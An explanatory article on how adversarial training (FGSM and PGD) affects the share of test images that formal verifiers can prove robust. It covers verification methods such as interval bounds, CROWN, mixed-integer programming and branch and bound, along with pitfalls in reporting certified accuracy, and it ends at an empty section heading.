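# How adversarial training changes the share of inputs a neural network can be certified robust on

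## What are the three training methods, and why does none of them give a proof?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of additions and multiplications. Training on many labelled pictures sets the coefficients, called weights. A network can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still fail on one that somebody has deliberately altered slightly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, made from a real one by a small and well-crafted change, on which the network gives the wrong output.

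The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image, and they found a barely visible change for every image on every network they studied. Random noise does far less harm. Accuracy was still 51% on handwritten digits with so much added noise that a person could hardly read them, but it was zero on digits with an adversarial distortion about one-sixteenth as large.

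*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the weakness to the way small changes to many inputs add up. If a unit sums n inputs with weights of average size m, then raising each input with a positive weight by ε and lowering each input with a negative weight by ε increases the sum by εmn, whereas random changes mostly cancel out. For an image of a digit with 784 pixels and an ε of 0.1, the increase is about 78 times m, although no pixel changes by more than 0.1.

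### The region around an input

To ask whether a network is robust, one first has to fix which changes count. The usual rule caps the change to each input value separately. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an attacker may move every value up or down by at most ε, the perturbation radius, and may move all of them at once. The permitted inputs form the ℓ∞ region ("L-infinity", after the norm that measures a change by its largest entry):

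all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every input value i

For two pixels, this is a square with sides of length 2ε, and for 784 pixels, it is a 784-dimensional box. A radius of 2/255, about 0.008, allows each value to change by up to two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

Most of these networks are ReLU classifiers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and adds constants. Between layers, every unit applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer gives each class a score, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive margin means the label is correct. In *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, Li, Xie and Li (2020) describe the problem as finding the smallest margin in the region.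 If that minimum is positive, the network is robust on the input at that radius.

### Three datasets and their usual radii

MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 × 28 greyscale pixels, giving 784 input values. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Each photograph is 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels, giving 3,072 input values. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) is closer to a practical use. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues describe it as having 51,840 images of road signs in 43 classes.

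MNIST allows large radii because nearly all its pixels are either black or white, and people can still read the digits easily after every pixel changes by 0.25. A radius above 0.5 would be pointless, since an attacker could turn any image into the same flat grey. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) used typical radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) trained at 8/255 on GTSRB.

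The perturbation radius used in training can differ from the one used in a later proof. In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks against perturbations of 8/255, about 0.031, then tried to prove robustness at radii from 0.001 to 0.008. The training radius can also differ between methods. On MNIST, Bosman and colleagues used 0.2 for single-step training and 0.3 for multi-step training, so a difference between those two networks may also reflect the radius, not just the number of steps.

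### The objective behind adversarial training

Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small over training images x with labels y. The loss is usually cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at each image with the worst loss in the region around it:

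minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. Solving the inner problem exactly would prove robustness whenever the maximum cross-entropy loss over the region was below log 2, about 0.693. A loss below log 2 means that the correct class has more than half of the probability, so no permitted perturbation could change the label.

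The loss of a deep network, as a function of its input, has many separate peaks, and no fast method is sure to find the highest. Adversarial training treats whatever point an attack reaches as the worst one. Danskin's theorem partly justifies this, because for smooth functions the gradient at an inner maximiser gives a valid direction for the outer minimisation. ReLU networks are not smooth and the attacks are only approximate, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

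### The three algorithms

Standard training takes a batch of images, computes the loss and runs one backward pass, the calculation that yields the gradient of the loss. It then moves the weights a small distance η against that gradient:

θ ← θ − η ∇θ L(θ, x, y)

That takes one gradient pass per batch and does not involve the neighbours of x. After such training, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues reached 99.2% accuracy, but only 6.4% on images with a single-step perturbation of radius 0.3.

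That single step is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by ε in that direction: δ = ε · sign(∇x L). For a linear two-class model this is exactly the worst perturbation. For a deep network it is a guess, based on the slope at one point. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, turned it into a competitive training method by starting from a random point. For each batch:

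1. Draw every entry of δ at random between −ε and ε.
2. Step: δ ← δ + α · sign(∇δ L(θ, x + δ, y)).
3. Clip every entry of δ back to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Update the weights: θ ← θ − η ∇θ L(θ, x + δ, y).

This takes two gradient passes, one for the perturbation and one for the weights, so an epoch (one run through the training set) takes about as much computation as two epochs of standard training. Wong and colleagues chose a step size α of 1.25ε. Their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 depended on the random start. From a zero start, the trained network classified 85.18% of clean test images correctly but 0.00% under a strong multi-step attack. With the random start, accuracy under attack was 44.01%, and with the longer step as well it was 46.06%. The collapse to zero is called catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial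 Training* that a random start does not always prevent it at larger radii.

PGD (projected gradient descent) training repeats steps 2 and 3 several times, with a smaller α, before it updates the weights. The clipping is the "projection" because it moves any value outside the region to the nearest edge. Training with N attack steps takes N + 1 gradient passes per batch. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST at radius 0.3 (41 passes) and 7 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 (8 passes). The term "PGD training" covers different numbers and sizes of steps. Deshmukh and colleagues, for example, typically took 20 steps of ε/4.

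The time per epoch is roughly proportional to the number of passes. On one graphics card, with the same speed-ups for both methods, Wong and colleagues measured 25.36 seconds per CIFAR-10 epoch for FGSM training and 104.94 for seven-step PGD training. The ratio is 4.1, close to the 4 expected from eight passes against two. PGD training needed only 10 epochs to reach 45% accuracy under attack, compared with 15 for FGSM, so it took a little under three times as long in total (17.5 minutes against 6.3).

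### One input, step by step

A toy case shows what the two attacks do. Take an image of two pixels, x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, a radius of 0.1, and a network with two classes whose margin is

m = 1.12 − x₁ − x₂ + 3 · max(0, x₁ − 0.54)

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), so it rises exactly when the margin m falls. Both attacks start from the random perturbation (0.01, −0.02). There the ReLU term is zero and raising either pixel lowers the margin, so both components of the loss gradient are positive.

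FGSM takes one step of 0.125 to (0.135, 0.105), which clipping reduces to (0.10, 0.10). PGD takes steps of 0.06 and first moves to (0.07, 0.04). Now x₁ is 0.57 and the ReLU term is on, so raising x₁ further would raise the margin. The sign for the first pixel therefore flips, and the second step leads to (0.01, 0.10).

| Point | Perturbation δ | Margin | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original image | (0, 0) | 0.12 | 0.635 |
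| Random start | (0.01, −0.02) | 0.13 | 0.630 |
| After the FGSM step | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.10 | 0.644 |
| After PGD step 1 | (0.07, 0.04) | 0.10 | 0.644 |
| After PGD step 2 | (0.01, 0.10) | 0.01 | 0.688 |
| True worst case | (0.04, 0.10) | −0.02 | 0.703 |

PGD finds a much worse point than FGSM because it recalculates the slope after moving. Both attacks still end with a positive margin, even though the network misclassifies the image at (0.54, 0.60), on the upper edge of the permitted square. More steps of the same size would not help, because the first pixel would keep jumping between 0.51 and 0.57, and the margin would alternate between 0.04 and 0.01. Ten steps of 0.01 from the original image do reach the worst point, but nobody could tell from the coarser attack's result that smaller steps were worth trying.

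### Why a failed attack is not a proof

The loss from any permitted perturbation is at most the worst-case loss. An attack therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and adversarial training reduces that bound. A proof needs an upper bound, and the worst-case loss can be large even when the lower bound is small, because the attack may miss the perturbations that cause it. The clearest example is FGSM training from a zero start, where the network learned to withstand the perturbations used in training but had no resistance to others of the same size.

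PGD is a much more effective search method, and Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust it. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do significantly better, though they granted that isolated higher peaks in the loss might exist. Their measured accuracy still fell as the search became more thorough. The same PGD-trained MNIST network scored 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20. Each figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, which may be lower by an unknown amount.

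Trying every perturbation is impossible. Even if pixels can take only the 256 levels of an image file, a radius of 2/255 leaves five choices for a typical value, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which gives about 10^2147 possible images. A verifier instead reasons about the whole region at once, for instance by computing a lower bound on the margin that holds everywhere in it. These bounds are often too low, so verifiers tend to underestimate robust accuracy, while attacks tend to overestimate it. For one CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, Xiao and colleagues report 50.61% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack and 41.40% provable accuracy. About 9% of the images withstood the attack, but the verifier did not prove them robust.

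Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, closed that gap on two of their networks, one of them adversarially trained, by finding either a proof of robustness or an adversarial example for every test image. The proofs came from a separate program, which they ran on the finished networks one image at a time. Neither FGSM nor PGD training produces such proofs, although certified training, another family of methods, does minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

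Adversarial training may produce a network on which a verifier succeeds more often. One way to test this is to train the same architecture three times, on clean images, on single-step perturbations and on PGD perturbations, then run the same verifier on all three networks at the same small radius and compare how many test images it can prove robust for each.

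## How does a verifier prove that one input is robust?

To prove robustness, a verifier has to show that the smallest margin in the region around an image is positive. Write f(x)ⱼ for the score of class j, and y for the correct class. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, express this smallest margin as:

M = the minimum of f(x′)ᵧ − f(x′)ⱼ over all classes j other than y and all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

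Most methods in this section compute a lower bound on M instead of its exact value. With ten classes, there are nine differences to bound.

For a network without ReLUs, the task would be trivial. Each difference would be a linear function w·x + b of the pixels, and its minimum over the region would be w·x + b − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), which a single FGSM step reaches. A network with ReLUs is linear only as long as none of them switches between on (passing its input through) and off (returning zero). With n ReLUs, there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that a naive solver has to go through all of them in the worst case, and that this also happens in practice.

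### Why the problem is NP-complete

A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if an algorithm can check a "yes" answer quickly when given the right evidence. NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Nobody has found an algorithm for any of them whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all of them.

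Katz and colleagues argued that verification is NP-complete by building networks that encode 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. In the network, each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, one ReLU computes

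y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The result is 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network then adds the results for all k clauses, and the sum equals k only if every clause holds. A program that could quickly decide whether any permitted input produces the output k would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

Pixels vary continuously, so the encoding also has to exclude inputs such as 0.5. Two more ReLUs per variable are enough, since for x between 0 and 1, ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) equals 0.5 only when x is 0 or 1. The original proof handled this step differently, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found a gap there and another in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed an input as the evidence, without showing that a suitable input always has a reasonably short description. Sälzer and Lange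 instead used the on/off state of every ReLU. Once those states are fixed, only linear constraints remain, and linear programming (optimising a linear function under linear inequalities) can find a matching input, or rule one out, in polynomial time.

Their repaired proof implies that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, so making a network shallow does not remove the difficulty. It also implies that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below some fixed limit, however many inputs there are, because the difficulty comes from the ReLUs that can switch between active and inactive.

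Approximate verification is also computationally hard. According to Li and colleagues, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee even a constant fraction of the radius that an exact verifier would prove, unless P = NP.

### A network with two ReLUs

The differences between the methods show up in a very small case. Suppose that a network has one input x, the original input is x = 0, the radius is 1, and the margin is

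m(x) = 0.3 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1

For negative x, both units are off and the margin is 0.3. For positive x, both are on and the margin is 0.3 + 2x − x = 0.3 + x. The true minimum margin is therefore 0.3, so the input is robust. Working through the cases like this is impractical for a network with thousands of units, so a verifier has to work from bounds on the individual units.

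### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method carries a lower and an upper limit for every unit through the network, one layer at a time. If the values z entering a layer lie between l and u, then the layer's output Wz + b lies between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. A ReLU then raises any negative limit to zero. In the example:

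1. The input of the first unit, 2x, lies between −2 and 2, and that of the second, x, lies between −1 and 1.
2. After the ReLUs, the first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1.
3. The margin is at least 0.3 + 0 − 1 = −0.7.

No input produces a margin of −0.7, because the first unit is zero only when x is zero or negative, while the second reaches 1 only at x = 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as if they varied independently, and it repeats this error at every layer of a deep network. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* reports that in the third layer of some MNIST networks, plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of units that could switch by 128.5%.

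The method is fast because it needs only four matrix-vector products per layer, about as much work as running the network a few times.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation tracks how each unit depends on its input. It starts from lower and upper limits, l and u, on the input z of every ReLU. These limits hold for the whole region around the image. If l is at least zero, the unit is always on and outputs z. If u is at most zero, the unit is always off and outputs zero. Both kinds of unit are stable, and a verifier can represent them exactly. If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable, meaning it may be on for some permitted perturbations and off for others. Because the verifier classifies units by their computed limits, loose limits make it treat some units that never switch as unstable.

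The graph of an unstable ReLU has a bend at zero, which linear constraints cannot reproduce. The tightest linear constraints for a single unit enclose the graph in a triangle. Its output r satisfies

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, and r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The third constraint is the straight line that joins the two ends of the graph. In the example, the second unit has l = −1 and u = 1, so its output is at most (x + 1)/2. The first unit is at least 0 and at least 2x. Together these give

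m ≥ 0.3 + max(0, 2x) − (x + 1)/2

The right-hand side is smallest at x = 0, where it equals −0.2. This bound is much better than −0.7 because both constraints now refer to the same x, but it still doesn't prove robustness. At x = 0, the relaxation allows the second unit to output 0.5, although its real output is 0.

Solving the full linear program for a large network is slow. Li and colleagues put it at several hours to several days for one input to a typical CIFAR-10 network, and the radius it can prove is usually 1.5 to 5 times smaller than an exact verifier's. CROWN and related methods avoid the linear program by replacing the two lower sides of the triangle with a single line, r ≥ αz, where α may be any number from 0 to 1. The verifier then starts at the margin and works backwards. It replaces each unit by its lower line if the unit raises the margin and by its upper line if the unit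 reduces it, until only a linear function of the pixels is left. The minimum of that function follows from the formula for networks without ReLUs. In the example:

m ≥ 0.3 + 2αx − (x + 1)/2 = −0.2 + (2α − 0.5)x

For x between −1 and 1, the minimum is −0.2 − |2α − 0.5|. A slope of 0 gives −0.7, no better than intervals, and a slope of 1 gives −1.7. The best slope, α = 0.25, gives the same −0.2 bound as the full linear program. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is sound wherever the search stops.

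When each constraint covers only one ReLU, no choice of slopes gives a tighter bound than the linear program. Multi-neuron relaxations can give tighter bounds by constraining several units jointly. In the example, the first unit's output is always twice the second's. Adding this constraint makes the margin 0.3 plus a non-negative number, which proves robustness. However, the number of such constraints can grow exponentially with the number of units in a group.

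### Semidefinite relaxation

A ReLU's output r also satisfies the quadratic equation r² = rz, which together with r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z describes it exactly. Semidefinite relaxation collects the products of all pairs of variables in a matrix. It then replaces the requirement that the entries be products of actual numbers with a weaker one, that the matrix be positive semidefinite (have no negative eigenvalues), which makes the problem convex. In the example, with x² ≤ 1 as the constraint on the input, the basic version again gives −0.2. On real networks, semidefinite bounds are usually tighter than those from the linear program, but Li and colleagues report running times of several hours to a day for networks with about a thousand units. *Beta-CROWN*, which introduced a faster bounding method, reports higher verified accuracy than semidefinite verifiers in about a thousandth of the time.

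### Mixed-integer programming

To get an exact answer, a verifier has to account for the two states of each unstable unit. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* does so with a switch a for each one, which must be either 0 (off) or 1 (on):

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·a, and r ≤ z − l(1 − a)

The third constraint forces r to be zero when a = 0, and the fourth forces r to equal z when a = 1. Stable units need no switch. The whole network becomes a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and general-purpose solvers exist for such problems.

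The example's two switches have four combinations. If both are off, x cannot be positive and the margin is 0.3. If both are on, x cannot be negative and the margin is 0.3 + x. The two mixed combinations are possible only at x = 0, where the margin is again 0.3. So the minimum margin is 0.3, and the proof succeeds. If the switches could take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints would describe the same triangle as before. The −0.2 of the linear relaxation corresponds to a second unit that is half on.

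Solvers begin with this relaxed version and force the switches to whole numbers only where necessary. Tight limits l and u reduce the work, because a unit they show to be stable needs no switch. The verifier in that study starts with fast-to-compute interval limits and runs the slower linear programs only for units whose state is still in doubt.

### Branch and bound

Mixed-integer solvers split problems into cases in a general way. Branch and bound for neural networks uses the same principle, but with the fast bounds of the CROWN family:

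1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the region. If it is positive, the proof is complete.
2. Look for a permitted input with a negative margin. If there is one, the input is not robust.
3. If neither step settles the question, choose an unstable ReLU and create two subproblems, one with the unit on and one with it off.
4. Repeat the procedure for each subproblem. The input is robust if every branch ends in a positive bound or turns out to contain no permitted input.

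Each split makes one more unit linear. Once a branch has no unstable units left, linear programming finds its exact minimum, so the procedure always reaches an answer given enough time. A verifier with this property is called complete. Interval bounds and the relaxations are incomplete on their own, because they may fail to prove a true claim no matter how long they run.

In the example, one split on the sign of x is enough. The margin is 0.3 + x when x ≥ 0 and 0.3 when x ≤ 0, so its minimum is 0.3 in both branches. The split fixes both units because they switch at the same point. Units in a real network rarely do, but fixing one often narrows the limits on others and makes some stable.

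The best-known verifier of this type is α,β-CROWN. It took first place in the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, as described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The α stands for the adjustable slopes and the β for a way of using the conditions that splitting creates. Take the branch x ≥ 0, where the margin is 0.3 + x. Bound propagation minimises over the original region, from −1 to 1, and would return −0.7 because it ignores the condition on x. But for any β ≥ 0, the term βx cannot be negative on this branch, so the verifier may subtract it and still have a valid lower bound:

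m ≥ 0.3 + x − βx

With β = 1 this gives 0.3. Shortening the interval would be simpler in one dimension, but in an image the input of a hidden unit depends on many pixels at once, so the condition cuts across the region at an angle and what remains is no longer a box. The β terms let the verifier keep the box and its simple formula. *Beta-CROWN* reports verification up to a thousand times as fast as branch and bound with linear programs.

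α,β-CROWN runs these calculations on graphics processors. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten the relaxation, and for smaller networks it can switch to mixed-integer programming. A recent addition comes from Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, who use linear constraints to clip the region that the verifier still has to search. On one set of control problems this reduced the total running time by more than half, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

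### Why small radii are easier to prove

If x varies between −ε and ε instead of −1 and 1, the true minimum is still 0.3 for every ε. The interval bound becomes 0.3 − ε, and the linear relaxation with the best slope gives 0.3 − ε/2.

| Radius ε | Interval bound | Linear relaxation | True minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
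| 1.0 | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

Intervals prove robustness only for radii below 0.3, and the linear relaxation only below 0.6. The input is still robust at both of those radii, so the failures come entirely from error in the bounds. That error grows with ε. The top of the triangle lies ε/2 above the bend of the ReLU, so halving the radius halves the largest possible error.

Both units in this table are unstable at every radius because they switch exactly at the original input. Most units in a real network switch at some other input, so a smaller radius may keep them from switching. Suppose the original input is x = 0.4. For any radius below 0.4, x stays positive, both units are always on, and the linear relaxation gives the exact minimum, 0.7 − ε, without splitting. At a radius of 0.5, x can be negative, so both units become unstable, and the linear relaxation gives 0.21 when the true minimum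 is 0.3. In deeper networks, loose limits in one layer widen the limits in the next, so more units there count as unstable.

For a complete verifier, the number of unstable units matters more than the size of the network. A network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, has at most 2¹⁰⁰ cases (about 10³⁰), while one with 200 ReLUs, all unstable, may have as many as 2²⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰). Verifiers usually check only a tiny fraction of these cases, because one good bound can close a branch that contains an enormous number of them.

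An experiment in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* shows how much the limits on the units matter. It used an MNIST network trained to be easy to certify, at a radius of 0.1. With limits computed over the small region around each test image, the solver explored an average of 1.91 subproblems per image and took 0.08 seconds, not counting the time to compute the limits. For at least half the images, it did not need to explore any. Computing the limits over all possible images instead raised the averages to about 650 subproblems and 56 seconds, with the same network, test images and radius. Looser limits leave more units unstable and also widen the triangles of units that were already unstable, and the experiment does not separate these two effects.

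Verification time also depends on how the network was trained. Li and colleagues estimate that complete verifiers can handle networks of up to about 100,000 units within several minutes if the training favoured certification, but only about 10,000 units in roughly six layers if it did not.

### The three outcomes of a query

A query asks about one network, one input and one radius, and it can end in three ways:

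- **Proved.** The lower bound on the margin is positive for the whole region, so no permitted perturbation changes the label.
- **Counterexample found.** The verifier has a specific permitted input that the network misclassifies.
- **Unresolved.** The time or memory ran out, or an incomplete method returned a bound that was not positive. The input may or may not be robust, and a certified accuracy does not count it as proved.

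The interval bound of −0.7 belongs in the third group and is not evidence that the input is vulnerable.

Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples on 3,373 queries in the main track of the 2026 competition, leaving about 6% without a correct answer. On six image classifiers trained for certification, the same verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 queries, or about 5%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. The rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks.

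Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof is harder to check. The competition does not yet require verifiers to supply proofs that another program could check. Its organisers instead deduct 150 points for a wrong answer, award 10 for a correct one, and include some queries with known answers. One set consists of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable.

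Rounding can also cause errors. Many verifiers' proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but computers run networks in finite precision, where the order of operations can change the last digits of a score. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which researchers exploited such rounding errors to make complete verifiers produce false proofs. Ladner and colleagues warn that whether an input very close to the decision boundary counts as a counterexample can depend on the software that runs the network.

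## How do single proofs add up to a verified share?

A verifier's result covers one image at one radius. To describe a whole network, researchers run the same query on many test images and count the proofs. Four counts matter, out of N test images at a fixed radius ε:

- C, the images that the network classifies correctly before any perturbation
- A, the images that it still classifies correctly under a given attack
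- R, the images on which it is robust, whether or not anyone can show it
- P, the images that the verifier proves robust

Clean accuracy is C/N, attack accuracy is A/N, true robust accuracy is R/N, and certified accuracy is P/N. The verified share of correct inputs is P/C, which has the same numerator as certified accuracy but a smaller denominator.

### Bounds from both sides

A sound verifier, meaning one that never proves a false claim, gives proofs only for robust images, so P is at most R. A robust image keeps its label under every permitted perturbation, including whichever one an attack picks, so R is at most A. Dividing by N gives

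certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, treat certified accuracy and attack accuracy as the ends of an interval that better verifiers and better attacks can narrow, sometimes until it closes completely. For one MNIST network at a radius of 0.1, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* reports counterexamples for 4.38% of the images and proofs for all the others, so the true robust accuracy is exactly 95.62%. Other networks leave a wide interval. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, measured 88.67% clean accuracy, 72.41% attack accuracy and roughly 0% certified accuracy on a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from about zero to 72.41%.

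Papers use the names for these quantities inconsistently. Mao and colleagues use "adversarial accuracy" for a figure they measure with attacks, while Bosman and colleagues use it for one that a verifier determines. The attack figure is an upper bound on the true value and the verifier figure is a lower bound, so a reader who compares them directly will overrate the network that was tested only with attacks.

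### Which images belong in the denominator

Bosman and colleagues note that most studies divide by all inputs but some leave out those that the network misclassified to begin with. The choice can reverse a comparison, as these invented figures show:

| | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct before perturbation | 950 | 700 |
| Proved robust | 570 | 490 |
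| Certified accuracy | 57% | 49% |
| Verified share of correct inputs | 60% | 70% |

Network A gives a correct and provably stable answer on more images. Network B has fewer correct answers, but a larger share of them are provably stable. Someone choosing a network to use would normally care more about certified accuracy, because a stable wrong answer is no use. The verified share helps separate robustness from ordinary accuracy, but it can make a poor network look good. A network that classified only ten very easy images correctly, and was provably robust on all ten, would have a verified share of 100% and a certified accuracy of 1%.

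Certified accuracy equals clean accuracy times the verified share. This matters for adversarial training, which often reduces clean accuracy somewhat. In the study by Bosman and colleagues, one fully connected GTSRB network had a test accuracy of 80.0% after standard training and 61.3% after PGD training. The PGD-trained version would need a verified share 1.3 times as high to match the standard version's certified accuracy.

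Dividing by C also means each network is scored on a different set of images. If the PGD-trained network misclassifies difficult images that the other network gets right, those images count only in the other network's denominator. A fairer comparison uses only images that both networks classify correctly, as Bosman and colleagues did when they correlated the robustness of individual images across networks.

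The denominator is sometimes unclear. Deshmukh and colleagues report 94% "verified accuracy" for a small PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 0.001. By their definition, a proof requires the true class to have the highest score, so a misclassified image should count as a failure and clean accuracy would have to be at least 94%. That is hard to believe for this kind of network, since the fully connected CIFAR-10 network that Bosman and colleagues trained with PGD reached only 51.0% test accuracy. The 94% is more likely a share of correctly classified images, so it is safer not to compare it with certified accuracies from other studies.

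### Time limits, memory and unresolved queries

Each query in the annual verification competition consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues explain that a time-out, an error and an answer of "unknown" all score zero. These outcomes also add nothing to certified accuracy.

Deshmukh and colleagues set a time limit of 60 seconds per image, Mao and colleagues 1,000 seconds, and Bosman and colleagues an hour per query. More time can only add proofs, so the share verified under a 60-second limit might rise under a longer one without any change to the network. Hardware has a similar effect. Bosman and colleagues used a single processor core for their fully connected MNIST networks, which does far less computation in an hour than the graphics cards they used for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

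Bosman and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks generally took more computation to verify than other networks. A short time limit may therefore affect them more, so that a comparison of training methods understates the benefit of adversarial training.

A verifier can run out of memory before it reaches its time limit. When Bosman and colleagues tested their search method on 12 standard-trained MNIST networks, 3,432 of the 107,495 queries timed out and 6,205 ran out of memory. An incomplete verifier may also fail to converge on an answer. Maleki and colleagues describe an MNIST network for which a semidefinite verifier alone certified 22% of the images. Trying a faster linear method first and using the semidefinite one only on the remaining images raised this to 36% and cut the running time from 156 minutes to 72. The semidefinite verifier is tighter, so in principle it should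 have certified every image that the linear one could, but it often failed to finish. The upper bound on robust accuracy was 48%, so even the combined method left 12% of the images undecided.

How a study counts unresolved queries matters most when there are many. Suppose a network classifies 100 images correctly, and the verifier returns 40 proofs, 20 counterexamples and 40 time-outs. The verified share is 40%. Leaving out the time-outs would raise it to 67%, but that assumes the unresolved images resemble the resolved ones, and they are probably harder. The results establish only that the robust share lies between 40% and 80%. Readers can work out this range if a study reports all three counts.

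### How many test images are enough

Complete verification is slow, so many studies use only a sample of the test set. If the images are a random sample of size n and the verifier proves a share p of them, the usual approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 60 of 100 images are verified, the 95% margin of error is 9.6 points, which gives a range of roughly 50% to 70%. At the same share, the margin is 4.2 points with 512 images and about 1 point with 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. Leaving out misclassified images widens the margin because fewer images remain. If a network classifies only 61 of 100 images correctly, a verified share of 60% among those 61 has a margin of about 12 points.

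Mao and colleagues report near-zero certified accuracy for their PGD-trained network, but they stopped after the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. If the verifier could certify 26% of all test images under that limit, a random sample of ten would still produce no proofs about one time in twenty. The result rules out a high certified accuracy under those conditions, but not one of 10% or 20%.

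Comparisons are more precise when both networks are tested on the same images. Suppose the verifier proves 60 of 100 images for one network and 70 for another. With separate samples, the difference would be 10 ± 13 points, which could easily be chance. If the images are the same, and the verifier proves 12 only for the second network and 2 only for the first, the margin of error shrinks to about 7 points, because the other 86 images have the same result for both networks. A study that publishes results for each image therefore allows a more precise comparison than one that gives only percentages.

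In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues examined how many images it takes to tell which of two networks is more robust. They compared the networks by the radius that all but a small, fixed share of images can withstand. They needed at least 200 images without assumptions about how robustness varies across images, but 100 were enough if they assumed a log-normal distribution (one whose logarithms follow a bell curve). The larger number is safer for adversarially trained networks, because Bosman and colleagues found that the robustness of most such networks did not fit a log-normal distribution.

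None of these intervals accounts for randomness in training. Two runs of the same method with different random starting weights produce different networks, and testing more images on one network cannot show how much results vary between runs.

### Finding each image's critical radius

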